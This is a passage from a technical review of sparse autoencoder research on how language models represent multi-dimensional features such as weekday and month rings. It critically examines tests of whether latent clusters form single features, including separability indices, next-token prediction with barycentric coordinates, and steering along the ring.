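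Two hubs can have different roles. The hub in the quantity cluster is active on every example and seems to represent what the examples have in common. The weekday hub is active only on names without a leading space and changes the meaning of the spokes. The "some of" and "all of" spokes fire together in varying proportions, while the weekday spokes do not.

A link to a hub may also be meaningless. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined a common test for parent and child latents, which requires the parent to be active on nearly all of the child's tokens. One latent for time, which fired on words such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of three others. Two were more specific time latents, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was also weakly active. Another latent, active on 20 percent of all tokens and with no clear meaning, passed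 as the parent of many unrelated latents. Jaccard similarity gives very frequent latents low scores, but it does not measure whether two latents have related meanings.

Cao and colleagues also require both latents' decoder directions to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect the child's concept. The political latent failed this requirement when tested as a child of the time latent. A similar test on the weekday cluster could use a probe for "Monday" without a space. If the hub and the Monday spoke combine to represent that token, both should align with the probe.

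Comparing encoder and decoder directions could provide another check. If a spoke has absorbed part of the hub's feature, the hub's encoder should have a negative component along the spoke's direction, which keeps the hub from firing, but the hub's decoder should not. If the hub has taken in part of a missing feature through hedging, that feature should appear in both the hub's encoder and its decoder. Neither pattern would prove that the model lacks a compositional code, but either would be a reason to distrust the relative strengths of the latents in that cluster.

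## How a sparse autoencoder divides a multi-dimensional feature

Absorption and hedging distort latents even when every feature has a single direction. A feature that needs a plane, like the days of the week, adds another difficulty because each latent has only one direction. Autoencoders often spread such a feature over dozens of latents, even though two or three could cover the whole plane. When that happens, a cluster of five or six latents holds only part of the feature.

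### How many latents a feature needs

The number depends on how many latents may fire together for one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature that occupies a d-dimensional subspace and look at its values at a fixed distance t from zero. The autoencoder may use at most k latents for any one value, and its reconstruction must come within ε of the true point. If k is at least d, then d perpendicular directions reconstruct every value exactly. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents N must satisfy

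N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error.

The proof compares areas. The feature's values lie on a sphere, and the subspace spanned by any k directions passes close to only a thin band of that sphere. Halving ε shrinks the area of each band by a factor of about 2^(d−k). N latents give at most about N^k bands, which together must cover the feature's values.

For a circle, with one latent per value and an allowed error of 10 percent of the radius, each latent's line covers 11.5 degrees at each end, so covering the whole circle takes 16 lines. Halving the allowed error doubles the number to 32. Comparing areas in the same way gives the minimum number of lines for a full sphere.

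| Dimensions (d) | Latents per value (k) | Latents for 10% error | Latents for 5% error | Growth of the bound when the error halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 | at least 200 | at least 800 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2 | at least 5 | at least 7 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |

These counts allow latents to have negative strengths. Actual latents can't, so each covers only one direction along its line, which roughly doubles the number needed when only one latent fires per value. The increase is small when enough latents can fire together, because d + 1 latents can reach every point in d dimensions with at most d of them active.

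The theorem also assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace, as a circle in a plane does. A curve that twists through three dimensions doesn't meet this assumption. If each value activates one latent, the number of latents the curve needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for the circle.

The bound is hard to apply mainly because k counts the latents active for a single feature, whereas standard autoencoders limit or penalise the total number of active latents, which is usually 30 or more. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain noise and several features at once, but in that version k is the total number of active latents. For a plane, the extended bound would apply only to an autoencoder with one active latent per token. The theorem therefore shows the effect of leaving a feature too few latents, but it doesn't show that training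 leaves it too few.

In a simulation from the same paper, each input combined four of 256 known features, which had between one and 16 dimensions, and a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents learned to reconstruct the inputs. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90 percent of the reconstruction within each feature's subspace. With 64 active latents per input, one-dimensional features used two latents, four-dimensional features used eight, and 16-dimensional features used 32. Two latents per dimension is what one would expect if each axis needs one latent for its positive direction and another for its negative direction.

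With only 32 active latents, the number for four dimensions stayed at eight, but the number for 16 dimensions rose to 647. The autoencoder also reconstructed the 16-dimensional features badly, explaining 47 percent of their variance instead of 93 percent, so the increase may partly reflect a failure to learn them. The simulation provides no evidence that a shortage of active latents splits features with few dimensions, like the weekdays.

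### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra latents

An L1 penalty can cause splitting even when the autoencoder already has enough latents to span a feature. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions of length one, and the model's activation is the point (2, 2). The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, with λ = 0.5. The penalty lowers each latent's best strength from 2 to 1.5. The loss is then 1.75, with 0.25 from the error and 1.5 from the penalty.

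Adding a third latent that points along the diagonal leaves the span as the same plane, but the new latent can represent the point alone. Its best strength is 2.33, the original two latents switch off, and the loss falls to 1.29. Most of the saving comes from the lower total strength needed to reach the point, which is 2.83 along the diagonal and 4 along the two axes (2 on each).

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for two or more dimensions, provided that λ is less than t/√d and the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere. The penalty leaves an error of size λ along every axis on which the basis latent is active. If a new unit-length direction has coordinates c, and its signs match those of the error, its inner product with the error is λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). The sum in brackets exceeds one unless the direction lies along an axis. Activating the new latent slightly therefore reduces the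 error by more than it adds to the penalty. Spare latents that duplicate the basis directions are also unstable, because turning a duplicate slightly towards the diagonal lowers the average loss.

The benefit of adding latents shrinks quickly as they fill the plane. Reaching a point midway between two latents 90 degrees apart takes 41 percent more total strength than using a single latent that points straight at it. The excess falls to 8 percent when the two latents are 45 degrees apart and to 2 percent when they are 22.5 degrees apart. At some point, an extra latent reduces the loss more if it represents a different feature.

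In the example, widening the dictionary turned an even blend of two latents into a single active latent, although the model's activation had not changed. So if a blend disappears in a wider dictionary, that is not evidence that the model has a separate category at that point.

Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that the theorem does not cover TopK training. TopK does not penalise strength, but it might still favour the diagonal latent because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another feature. This is a different argument, and nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes ideal strengths, which a one-step encoder may not find. Of the autoencoders Clarke and colleagues studied, the theorem is relevant to the ReLU ones for GPT-2 Small, but not directly to the JumpReLU ones for Gemma-2-2b.

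Real dictionaries have some redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped latents with similar decoder directions. For each group of more than three latents, they counted the dimensions that hold 80 percent of the variation. The median group had 2.2 latents per dimension in GPT-2 Small and 1.7 in Mistral 7B. This is only weak evidence of splitting, since five perpendicular directions would already have 1.25 by the same measure.

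Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyzes how an ideal dictionary under the L1 objective changes as it widens. It divides the data more and more finely until every ray of data points has its own latent and no blends are left. Reaching this limit requires far more latents than data points, so no real dictionary gets there, but the trend agrees with Clarke and colleagues' finding that clusters become smaller and rarer with width.

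Dorrell also shows that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one does. This result would rule out a cluster whose spokes never fire without the hub. The quantity cluster in Gemma-2-2b appears to have this structure, but the autoencoder it was found in did not use an L1 penalty.

### Curved features and the supply of latents

An autoencoder has to share a fixed number of latents among all the features it might learn. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as this allocation problem. ("Manifold" is the usual term for a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle.) If feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and has nᵢ latents, the average loss is

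p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is present. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. If all features were like this, a dictionary of N latents would learn the N most common ones.

Adding latents can keep lowering an autoencoder's loss on a curved feature. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

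Common curved features could therefore take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the number of latents in the dictionary. If β is smaller, the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide learns only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was curved and all the others were either on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

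Real features may need fewer latents than the circle. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a fixed threshold to pick out an arc, and the width of that arc changes with the radius. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at a radius of 1, within 63 degrees at a radius of 2, and never at a radius of 0.5. The weekday plots of Engels and colleagues also vary in intensity, so a varying radius may be the more realistic case. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders for language models waste latents on curved features.

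### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an autoencoder can represent a feature. Suppose the feature's span has k dimensions. In capture, a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every value of the feature to within a small error. The strengths change from value to value, but the group does not. In tiling, each latent covers a different part of the feature's range. In dilution, several latents fire on each value and their ranges overlap, but no group of k latents reconstructs the whole feature. (Bhalla and colleagues call a clean division shattering, and count dilution as a second form of tiling.)

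Here k is the number of dimensions the feature spans, which can be larger than the number of ways it can vary. One angle gives a position on a circle, but the circle spans a plane, so k is 2. Two angles give a position on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and Bhalla and colleagues use a version with k = 4.

Each pattern should produce different Ising model couplings, which are positive between latents that tend to fire together and negative between latents that exclude each other.

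| | Latents involved | Active on one value | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The whole group | Mostly positive |
| Tiling | Many more than k | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more than k | An overlapping subset | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues count each coupling as +1 or −1 and average over all pairs in a group. Seven latents that each fire on a different day of the week form 21 pairs, and if all their couplings were negative, the average would be −1. Adding a hub latent with a positive coupling to each of the seven creates seven more pairs and raises the average to −0.5. This group could count as either tiling or dilution, depending on the threshold.

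Negative couplings are also hard to detect in ordinary text. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they fire together about once in 100 million tokens. In a sample of two million tokens, we would expect never to see them fire together, whether or not they exclude each other. Detecting the exclusion requires a sample with many examples of the feature.

The definition of capture also fits a ring poorly. It allows only two latents, but covering a circle centred on zero takes three because latent strengths cannot be negative. Two are enough only if the decoder's bias shifts the circle.

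In theory, an idealised encoder achieves capture under the condition described earlier, that the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between decoder directions is below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a three-dimensional feature, the limit is 0.2, or 78.5 degrees. The condition applies to the whole dictionary, so a single pair of similar latents anywhere removes the guarantee. Seven latents spaced evenly around one circle are enough to violate the condition.

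The guarantee applies to a given dictionary and requires an encoder that picks latents one at a time and recomputes the strengths after each choice. It doesn't cover whether training produces such a dictionary. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, an L1 penalty pushes training away from such a dictionary, because adding directions within the span lowers the loss.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data whose features were shapes they chose: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the 48 shapes to the same average size and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at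 once.

To measure how well latents captured each shape, they selected latents by how much of the shape's variation the decoder directions explained, as in the comparison of similarity measures. They then checked how much of the shape those latents reconstructed at the activation strengths the autoencoder gave them.

Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when about four latents were active per data point. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents. When many more were active, redundant latents fired on each point and the shapes became diluted.

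Small groups did best with four active latents, which is surprisingly few. A torus alone needs four latents, and the average shape has between two and three dimensions, so capturing four shapes exactly would take about ten active latents. With four, there is only one per shape on average, so even at their best setting the small groups did not hold every shape completely. The Ising couplings separated the shapes most clearly with more active latents, roughly 8 to 16.

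The artificial data are also much less crowded than a language model's activations. The 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total, so they all fit in the space. The autoencoder had about four latents for each of those dimensions.

### Features in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues applied the same measure to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per token). Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The features included colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. Most prompts followed templates, such as "They are 40 years old."

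Adding latents improved the fit, which levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each feature's number of dimensions. This would be expected from dilution, where the feature's shape survives in the reconstruction, but each latent accounts for only a patch of it and different latents often account for the same patch.

The result is an average over features and autoencoders, so some individual features might be captured. The selection method may also overstate the number of latents needed. It selects latents by their decoder directions, not by whether they fire, so it can choose a latent that points the right way but rarely fires. A different search might find a smaller group that works as well.

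Autoencoders also differ in how they divide the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly between autoencoders, but activations on examples of a single feature matched strongly. The autoencoder therefore seems to affect which latents represent a feature more than it affects how the feature's values are arranged.

Latents can divide a feature without each covering one continuous stretch of it, as the latents for years show. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts consisting of "The date is" followed by one of 199 years, and plotted the ten main latents in each autoencoder. The latents' strengths rose and fell smoothly, with overlapping ranges. In most autoencoders, some latents peaked every ten years, on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

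A latent for years ending in 3 cannot distinguish 1983 from 1993, and a latent for the 1990s cannot distinguish 1993 from 1994, but the two together identify 1993. The latents thus group the years in two overlapping ways, by last digit and by decade, rather than dividing them into separate neighbouring regions. If the years lay on a helix that turned once every decade, though, years with the same last digit would lie on the same side, so a digit latent would still cover one connected part of the shape.

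The digit latents, which peak every ten years, may simply be responding to the final token. Bhalla and colleagues took activations from that token, and because Llama 3 models split numbers into groups of up to three digits, the final token of "1993" is probably just "3". If the digit latents respond only to that token, then only the decade latents would show that the model had combined the year's tokens.

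### Small clusters as fragments

A small cluster can leave out much of a feature's activation, as the months in Mistral 7B show. In the autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that fired on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month's name but on less than 1 percent of background tokens. The twelve that made the largest contributions around the ring of months supplied only 28 percent of the group's total activation on month names. A cluster of those twelve might still look complete because there are twelve months. Some of the other 65 latents may respond to dates in general, so the real shortfall could be smaller.

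Most of the clusters that Clarke and colleagues describe have five to eight latents, and some lack a latent for a particular value, such as May or "one". When the input has that value, the cluster's contribution may be close to zero, as if the feature were absent.

Missing latents also change the other latents' shares of the total strength. If three latents have strengths of (2, 1, 1) and the cluster leaves out the third, the shares of the first two appear to be 67 and 33 percent instead of 50 and 25. The ratio between them is still 2 to 1, so ratios within an incomplete cluster are more reliable than shares. Neither ratios nor shares show how many dimensions the feature has, because two latents span at most a plane.

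One way to find some of these gaps is to add latents to a cluster and measure how well it reconstructs labelled examples of the feature. The cluster is probably complete if the fit stops improving at its original size, but it is a fragment if the fit keeps improving, as it did for the features in Llama.

### Why related features lie close together

A cluster can also combine features that the model keeps separate. Features that often occur together can have similar directions even if they are not part of one multi-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) explains why, using a small model called bag-of-words superposition.

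Each example records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia, using a one or a zero for each word. A network is trained to compress this list into m numbers and then rebuild it. The network stands in for the language model, not the sparse autoencoder, and like the language model it has to store more features than it has dimensions. The advantage is that its features are known in advance, one for each word.

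If fⱼ is one when word j is present and wⱼ is the word's direction in the compressed space, the rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The middle term is the interference from other words, which can be useful because words do not occur independently. For example, "December" often appears in the same passage as "Christmas", so giving them similar directions lets the network use one to help reconstruct the other. When a passage lists all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. If words did occur independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep it small or negative so that the ReLU could remove it.

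The effect can be large for less common words. The network can barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it is the only word present, but in 81 percent of the passages that contain it, the surrounding words improve the reconstruction. The negative bias and the ReLU usually prevent the same words from producing "Beatles" when it is absent.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing each of d words in its own direction takes a total squared weight of about d, while using the m main directions of variation takes only m. Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should therefore both favour this arrangement. Prieto and colleagues found that words clustered by meaning when m was 200. The clusters faded when m was 800, but adding weight decay brought them back.

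The months formed a ring because "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". But the months in this model are twelve separate features, each present or absent, and several can be present at once. A ring of directions therefore doesn't show that a model represents the month as a position in a plane.

A similar shape can also arise because a network computes with a quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not have shaped the representation. A linear probe still recovered the positions of cities left out of its training, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of the representation that encodes the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing that part reduced it to 22 percent.

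If GPT-2 Small represents the days of the week as seven separate features that lie close together, each latent in the weekday cluster matches one feature, and the autoencoder has not split anything. If the model computes with a position on the ring, the seven latents are pieces of one feature. The order of the days around the ring doesn't show which is true, because neighbouring days are close in the calendar and also tend to appear together in text.

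## Testing whether a combination says more than its best latent

The shape of a cluster's plot cannot show whether its latents form one feature or several. Researchers have therefore measured whether the cluster's points split into simpler parts, checked whether a point's position in the cluster predicts the next token better than any single latent does, and moved the model's activation to see whether its output changes accordingly. The results are more encouraging for large groups of latents than for clusters of two to six.

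### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into simpler features in either of two ways. Take the feature's points in a plane and choose a pair of perpendicular axes, so that each point has coordinates a and b. The feature is separable if, for some choice of axes, the two coordinates are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

Latitude and longitude are an example of a separable feature. Every place has both, but if the two are treated as independent, the pair does not count as one two-dimensional feature. A feature is a mixture if, for some choice of axes a and b, some but not all of the points lie exactly on the line b = 0. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

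Taken literally, this definition would rule out almost every cluster of sparse autoencoder latents. The encoder sets weak latents to exactly zero, so every token that activates only one latent of a cluster lies on that latent's line. If there are any such tokens, the cluster is a mixture, even if many other tokens activate several of its latents at once. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores to measure how reducible a cluster is.

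The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations of the axes:

S = min I(a; b)

I is the mutual information, in bits. Zero means that some rotation makes the coordinates independent. I is estimated by trying 1,000 angles and counting the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow straight band:

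M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²])

Here f is a point, and v and c set the band's direction and position. The band extends on either side of its centre line by ε (usually 0.1) times the points' typical distance from that line. A value near 1 means almost all the points lie along a single line.

High S and low M suggest an irreducible feature. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small has S = 0.95 bits and M = 0.475, so one band covers nearly half of its points. That is far from a clean ring, but most other clusters score worse. A cluster's rank depends on how the two scores are combined. The months cluster ranks 28th of 1,000 when Engels and colleagues multiply S by 1 − M, but 105th when they rank on each score separately and combine the ranks.

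### How a star scores

The earlier star of unrelated latents for football, recipes and computer code is a useful check on these scores because we know the right answer. Every token lies on one of three arms, so the star is a mixture by the strict definition.

But on both measures, the star looks more irreducible than the weekday cluster. A band along one arm contains that arm's third of the tokens and a few more near the centre, so M is about 0.36. S is roughly 2.6 bits, because the arms are thin lines and one coordinate nearly determines the other. Noise would thicken the arms and lower S, but it would not raise M much.

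The mixture index has this weakness because it tests one line at a time. It detects a feature in which most points lie along a single line, but the more arms a cluster has, the smaller the share of points on each. Seven tight clumps at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 0.29, since no line passes through more than two of them. For a star-shaped cluster, counting the tokens that lie well away from every arm would be more informative.

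The separability index can mislead when topics are correlated. Latents for football and for the word "goal" fire together more often than chance, so their strengths are not independent, and if few tokens activate only one of them, M is low too. The pair would then score as irreducible even though each latent has its own clear meaning. The definitions are purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so a high score cannot show that the model uses the plane as a unit.

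### Predicting the next token

Levinson's test comes closer to measuring whether the model uses the combination. If a model tracks a mixture of hidden states, as the small transformers trained on artificial data do, a token's position in the mixture should help predict the model's next output better than a single latent does.

The candidates were the 13 clusters from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B that passed Levinson's geometric screening, and the controls were the three random groups of latents that also passed. AANet, the simplex-fitting network, converts each cluster contribution into barycentric coordinates and reconstructs the contribution from them. Both steps can be nonlinear, so the coordinates need not be proportional to activation strengths. Levinson fitted each group with two to seven corners and looked for the number beyond which adding corners improved the fit only slightly. The 13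 clusters have between 4 and 26 latents each. Eleven clusters have three corners and two have four.

The same pipeline had worked on a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes at once. It found a separate cluster for each process, and the clusters predicted the true hidden states with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) between 0.31 and 0.89. Levinson knew the right answer in advance in that experiment, but there is no such answer for Gemma.

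For each Gemma cluster, Levinson picked the 50 vocabulary tokens whose predicted log-probability varied most across the samples. One linear regression predicted each token's log-probability from the barycentric coordinates. Other regressions each used a single latent's activation strength, and the best of these served as the baseline. All scores came from held-out data. A cluster passed if the coordinates' advantage over the best latent across the 50 tokens was statistically significant. Levinson ran the comparison separately for samples near the corners and samples in the interior of the simplex.

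Five of the 13 clusters passed in at least one region, and none of the random ones did. These are the five, along with the three other clusters that have six latents or fewer:

| Cluster | Latents | Tokens where coordinates win, near corners | Tokens where coordinates win, interior | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Both |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Both |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Interior |
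| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Interior |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | Near corners |
| 512_22 | 6 | 0% | 4% | Neither |
| 768_306 | 5 | 16% | 0% | Neither |
| 768_210 | 4 | 0% | 0% | Neither |

Only one of the four small clusters, 768_596, passed, and only near its corners. There its coordinates reached an average R² of 0.269, compared with 0.217 for the best latent. In the interior, where the blends are, the coordinates scored −0.003, slightly worse than always guessing the average, while the best latent scored 0.093.

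### Several coordinates against one latent

The comparison gives the coordinates an advantage. Three corners provide two independent numbers, since the third weight follows from the other two, while the regression they are compared with uses only one. Testing on held-out data keeps the extra number from improving the score through overfitting, but two numbers can still hold more information than one, even when no token is a blend.

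Suppose a token's log-probability averages −2 at one corner, −4 at the second and −6 at the third. Each corner has its own latent, which fires at a constant strength there and nowhere else. The coordinates identify the corner, so they account for all of the variation between corners. The first corner's latent separates that corner from the other two but doesn't distinguish between those two, so it accounts for only 75 percent. The combination therefore passes the test, even though the three latents could be as unrelated as football, recipes and code. Levinson argues that passing the test rules out this kind of tiling, but that would be true only if one latent always accounted for all of the variation when several latents divide the samples between them.

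Cluster 768_596 looks much like this example. At each of its three corners, a single latent supplies at least 97 percent of the cluster's activation. Levinson interprets the corners as third, first and second person, but the automatic labels for the three dominant latents are programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases. The second-person corner is especially doubtful. A language model given text from near that corner matched it to the description with an accuracy of only 0.069, yet 8,258 of the 10,536 near-corner samples lie there. Levinson calls this corner a phantom vertex and suggests that it represents a common default state.

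The interior results for the larger clusters are better evidence, since a position between corners might matter there, but they have other possible explanations. In cluster 512_229, the same latent supplies essentially all of the activation at two of the three corners, so those corners can differ only in how strongly it fires. AANet's coordinates can vary nonlinearly with that strength, so they may beat a linear regression on the latent by fitting a curve. Cluster 512_181 has the most consistent advantage, but Levinson acknowledges that its 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions. Only seven of them supply at least 1 percent of the activation at any corner.

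The missing comparison is a regression on all of the cluster's activation strengths at once. If it predicted as well as the coordinates, the latents would be more informative together only because each contributes separate information. If the coordinates still predicted better, the next step would be to allow each latent a nonlinear effect in the regression. If the coordinates predicted better than that regression too, it would be good evidence that the balance between latents matters.

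The three random clusters don't fill this gap. According to a table caption in the paper, one of them passed in the interior, but the table's rows and the text both report that none did. Even if none passed, that could be chance. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, the five passes among the 16 clusters would all miss the three random ones about 29 percent of the time. The random clusters also have 17, 47 and 51 latents, too many to serve as controls for a cluster of four to six.

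The very small p-values, below 10⁻¹⁴ for cluster 768_596, need similar caution because the test treats the 50 tokens as independent. Their log-probabilities come from the same samples and are probably correlated.

### Interventions on calendar circles

A position can predict an output without causing it, so researchers test for causation by changing the activation partway through the model and letting the remaining layers run.

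Engels and colleagues did this with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it got 8 weekday and 10 month questions right. A model can therefore have these circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic, and these experiments provide little evidence about what the GPT-2 clusters are for.

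They trained a linear probe to find a circle in the first five principal components of the activations on the day or month. They then moved the activation from one day's point on the circle to another's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The plane therefore holds nearly all the information about the day that later layers need for this task. Averaging out the rest also removes any information about the day stored elsewhere in the activation, so the experiment shows that the plane is sufficient, but not that the model normally uses only the plane.

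The most direct causal test of a cluster's span is an intervention on Mistral 7B that moves the weekday within a plane from a cluster of autoencoder latents. At layer 8, this lowered the original answer's score relative to the new one's to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task's activations. When both layer 8 planes were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, at −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. So the autoencoder's plane seems less specific to one layer and task.

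This is good evidence for a plane, though perhaps not for a small cluster. Engels and colleagues expect an autoencoder to learn many latents for a two-dimensional feature, so the weekday plane may come from a large group. They also didn't compare the plane with single latents. If each day had its own latent, switching off Monday's and switching on Thursday's would move the activation between the same two points.

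Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. However, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but calculates the answer with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Changing the month on the circle would still change the answer, because it changes one of the numbers being added. The intervention results can therefore be right even if the circle only stores the month.

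### Between the days

If the weekday plane represents position continuously, points between two days should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifted it towards Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along the ring instead of jumping between days. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, and steered the model from one day to another in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, whereas probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along a straight line with the same endpoints. The output probabilities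 differed from those the model produces without intervention by an average distance of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line.

The experiments on the ring of weekdays did not use autoencoder latents, but their result matters for clusters. Shifting activation strength from one latent to another moves the cluster's contribution along a straight line. If one latent represents Monday and another Thursday, an even blend of the two would fall inside the ring, where the model does not produce Tuesday or Wednesday. Following the curve would require the latents for the days in between. A point in a cluster's span may therefore have no meaning, even if it lies between two points that do.

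Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that even the curve has no meaning between the days. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring at layer 2, so that 26 more layers could process the change before they measured the result. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. At layer 28 the change was smooth, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. This layer is close to the output, so a gradual change there turns almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities.

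Gupta and colleagues also measured, at many points inside and outside the ring, how much a small change at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was smallest along seven spokes, one for each day, and larger between them. Earlier work suggests that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues caution that this link is not fully understood, and that scores for the weekday names account for much of the pattern.

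They also tested more directly whether points between the days on the ring represent the time of day. Clock times shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

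Uncertainty between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between spokes either. The test compared sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" with versions that favoured one day more or less strongly. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, and its angle to that spoke stayed about the same. At an even split, the activation was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence gave one day as certain.

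If ambiguous words behaved the same way, uncertainty would appear in a cluster as one latent firing more weakly, and the blends in the "how" cluster would need another explanation. The comparison is loose, however, because the sentence describes a flight that leaves on different days, not a word whose meaning is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are discrete. Colours or quantities such as "most of" might occupy the space between their neighbours even if weekdays do not.

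When Gupta and colleagues projected weekdays from ordinary web text onto the plane, the points for each day scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, enough to overlap with the next day and obscure the seven spokes. When they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of all seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted every day in the same way. Someone who projected the original points onto a cluster's span could easily have mistaken this scatter for a continuum of blends.

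### Steering small clusters and large groups

Among these causal tests, only Levinson's covers clusters known to be small. For each pair of corners in a cluster, Levinson added to the model's activation a vector pointing towards the target corner, let the model continue the text, and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched the target's description. The test required at least two corners that the judge could recognise in ordinary text, which eight of the 13 clusters had.

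Cluster 768_596 scored highest, at 0.419. One random cluster scored 0.358, higher than the other seven real clusters. Each score is the best of nine combinations of steering strength and duration, which favours clusters whose results vary a lot. The score for 768_596 came mainly from steering between third and first person, with accuracies of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other.

Of the five clusters that passed the prediction test, only this one qualified for steering. Levinson emphasises that it is the only cluster to do well on both, but none of the others could have done so. Levinson also did not steer with single latents, so it is unknown whether the dominant latent at each corner would have worked as well as the cluster.

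Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for much larger groups in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Their groups span many layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they took every latent that ranked among the five strongest in its layer on any token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. After removing latents that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a component. They then chose by hand the components that best represented a country, a word or a relation such as "capital city".

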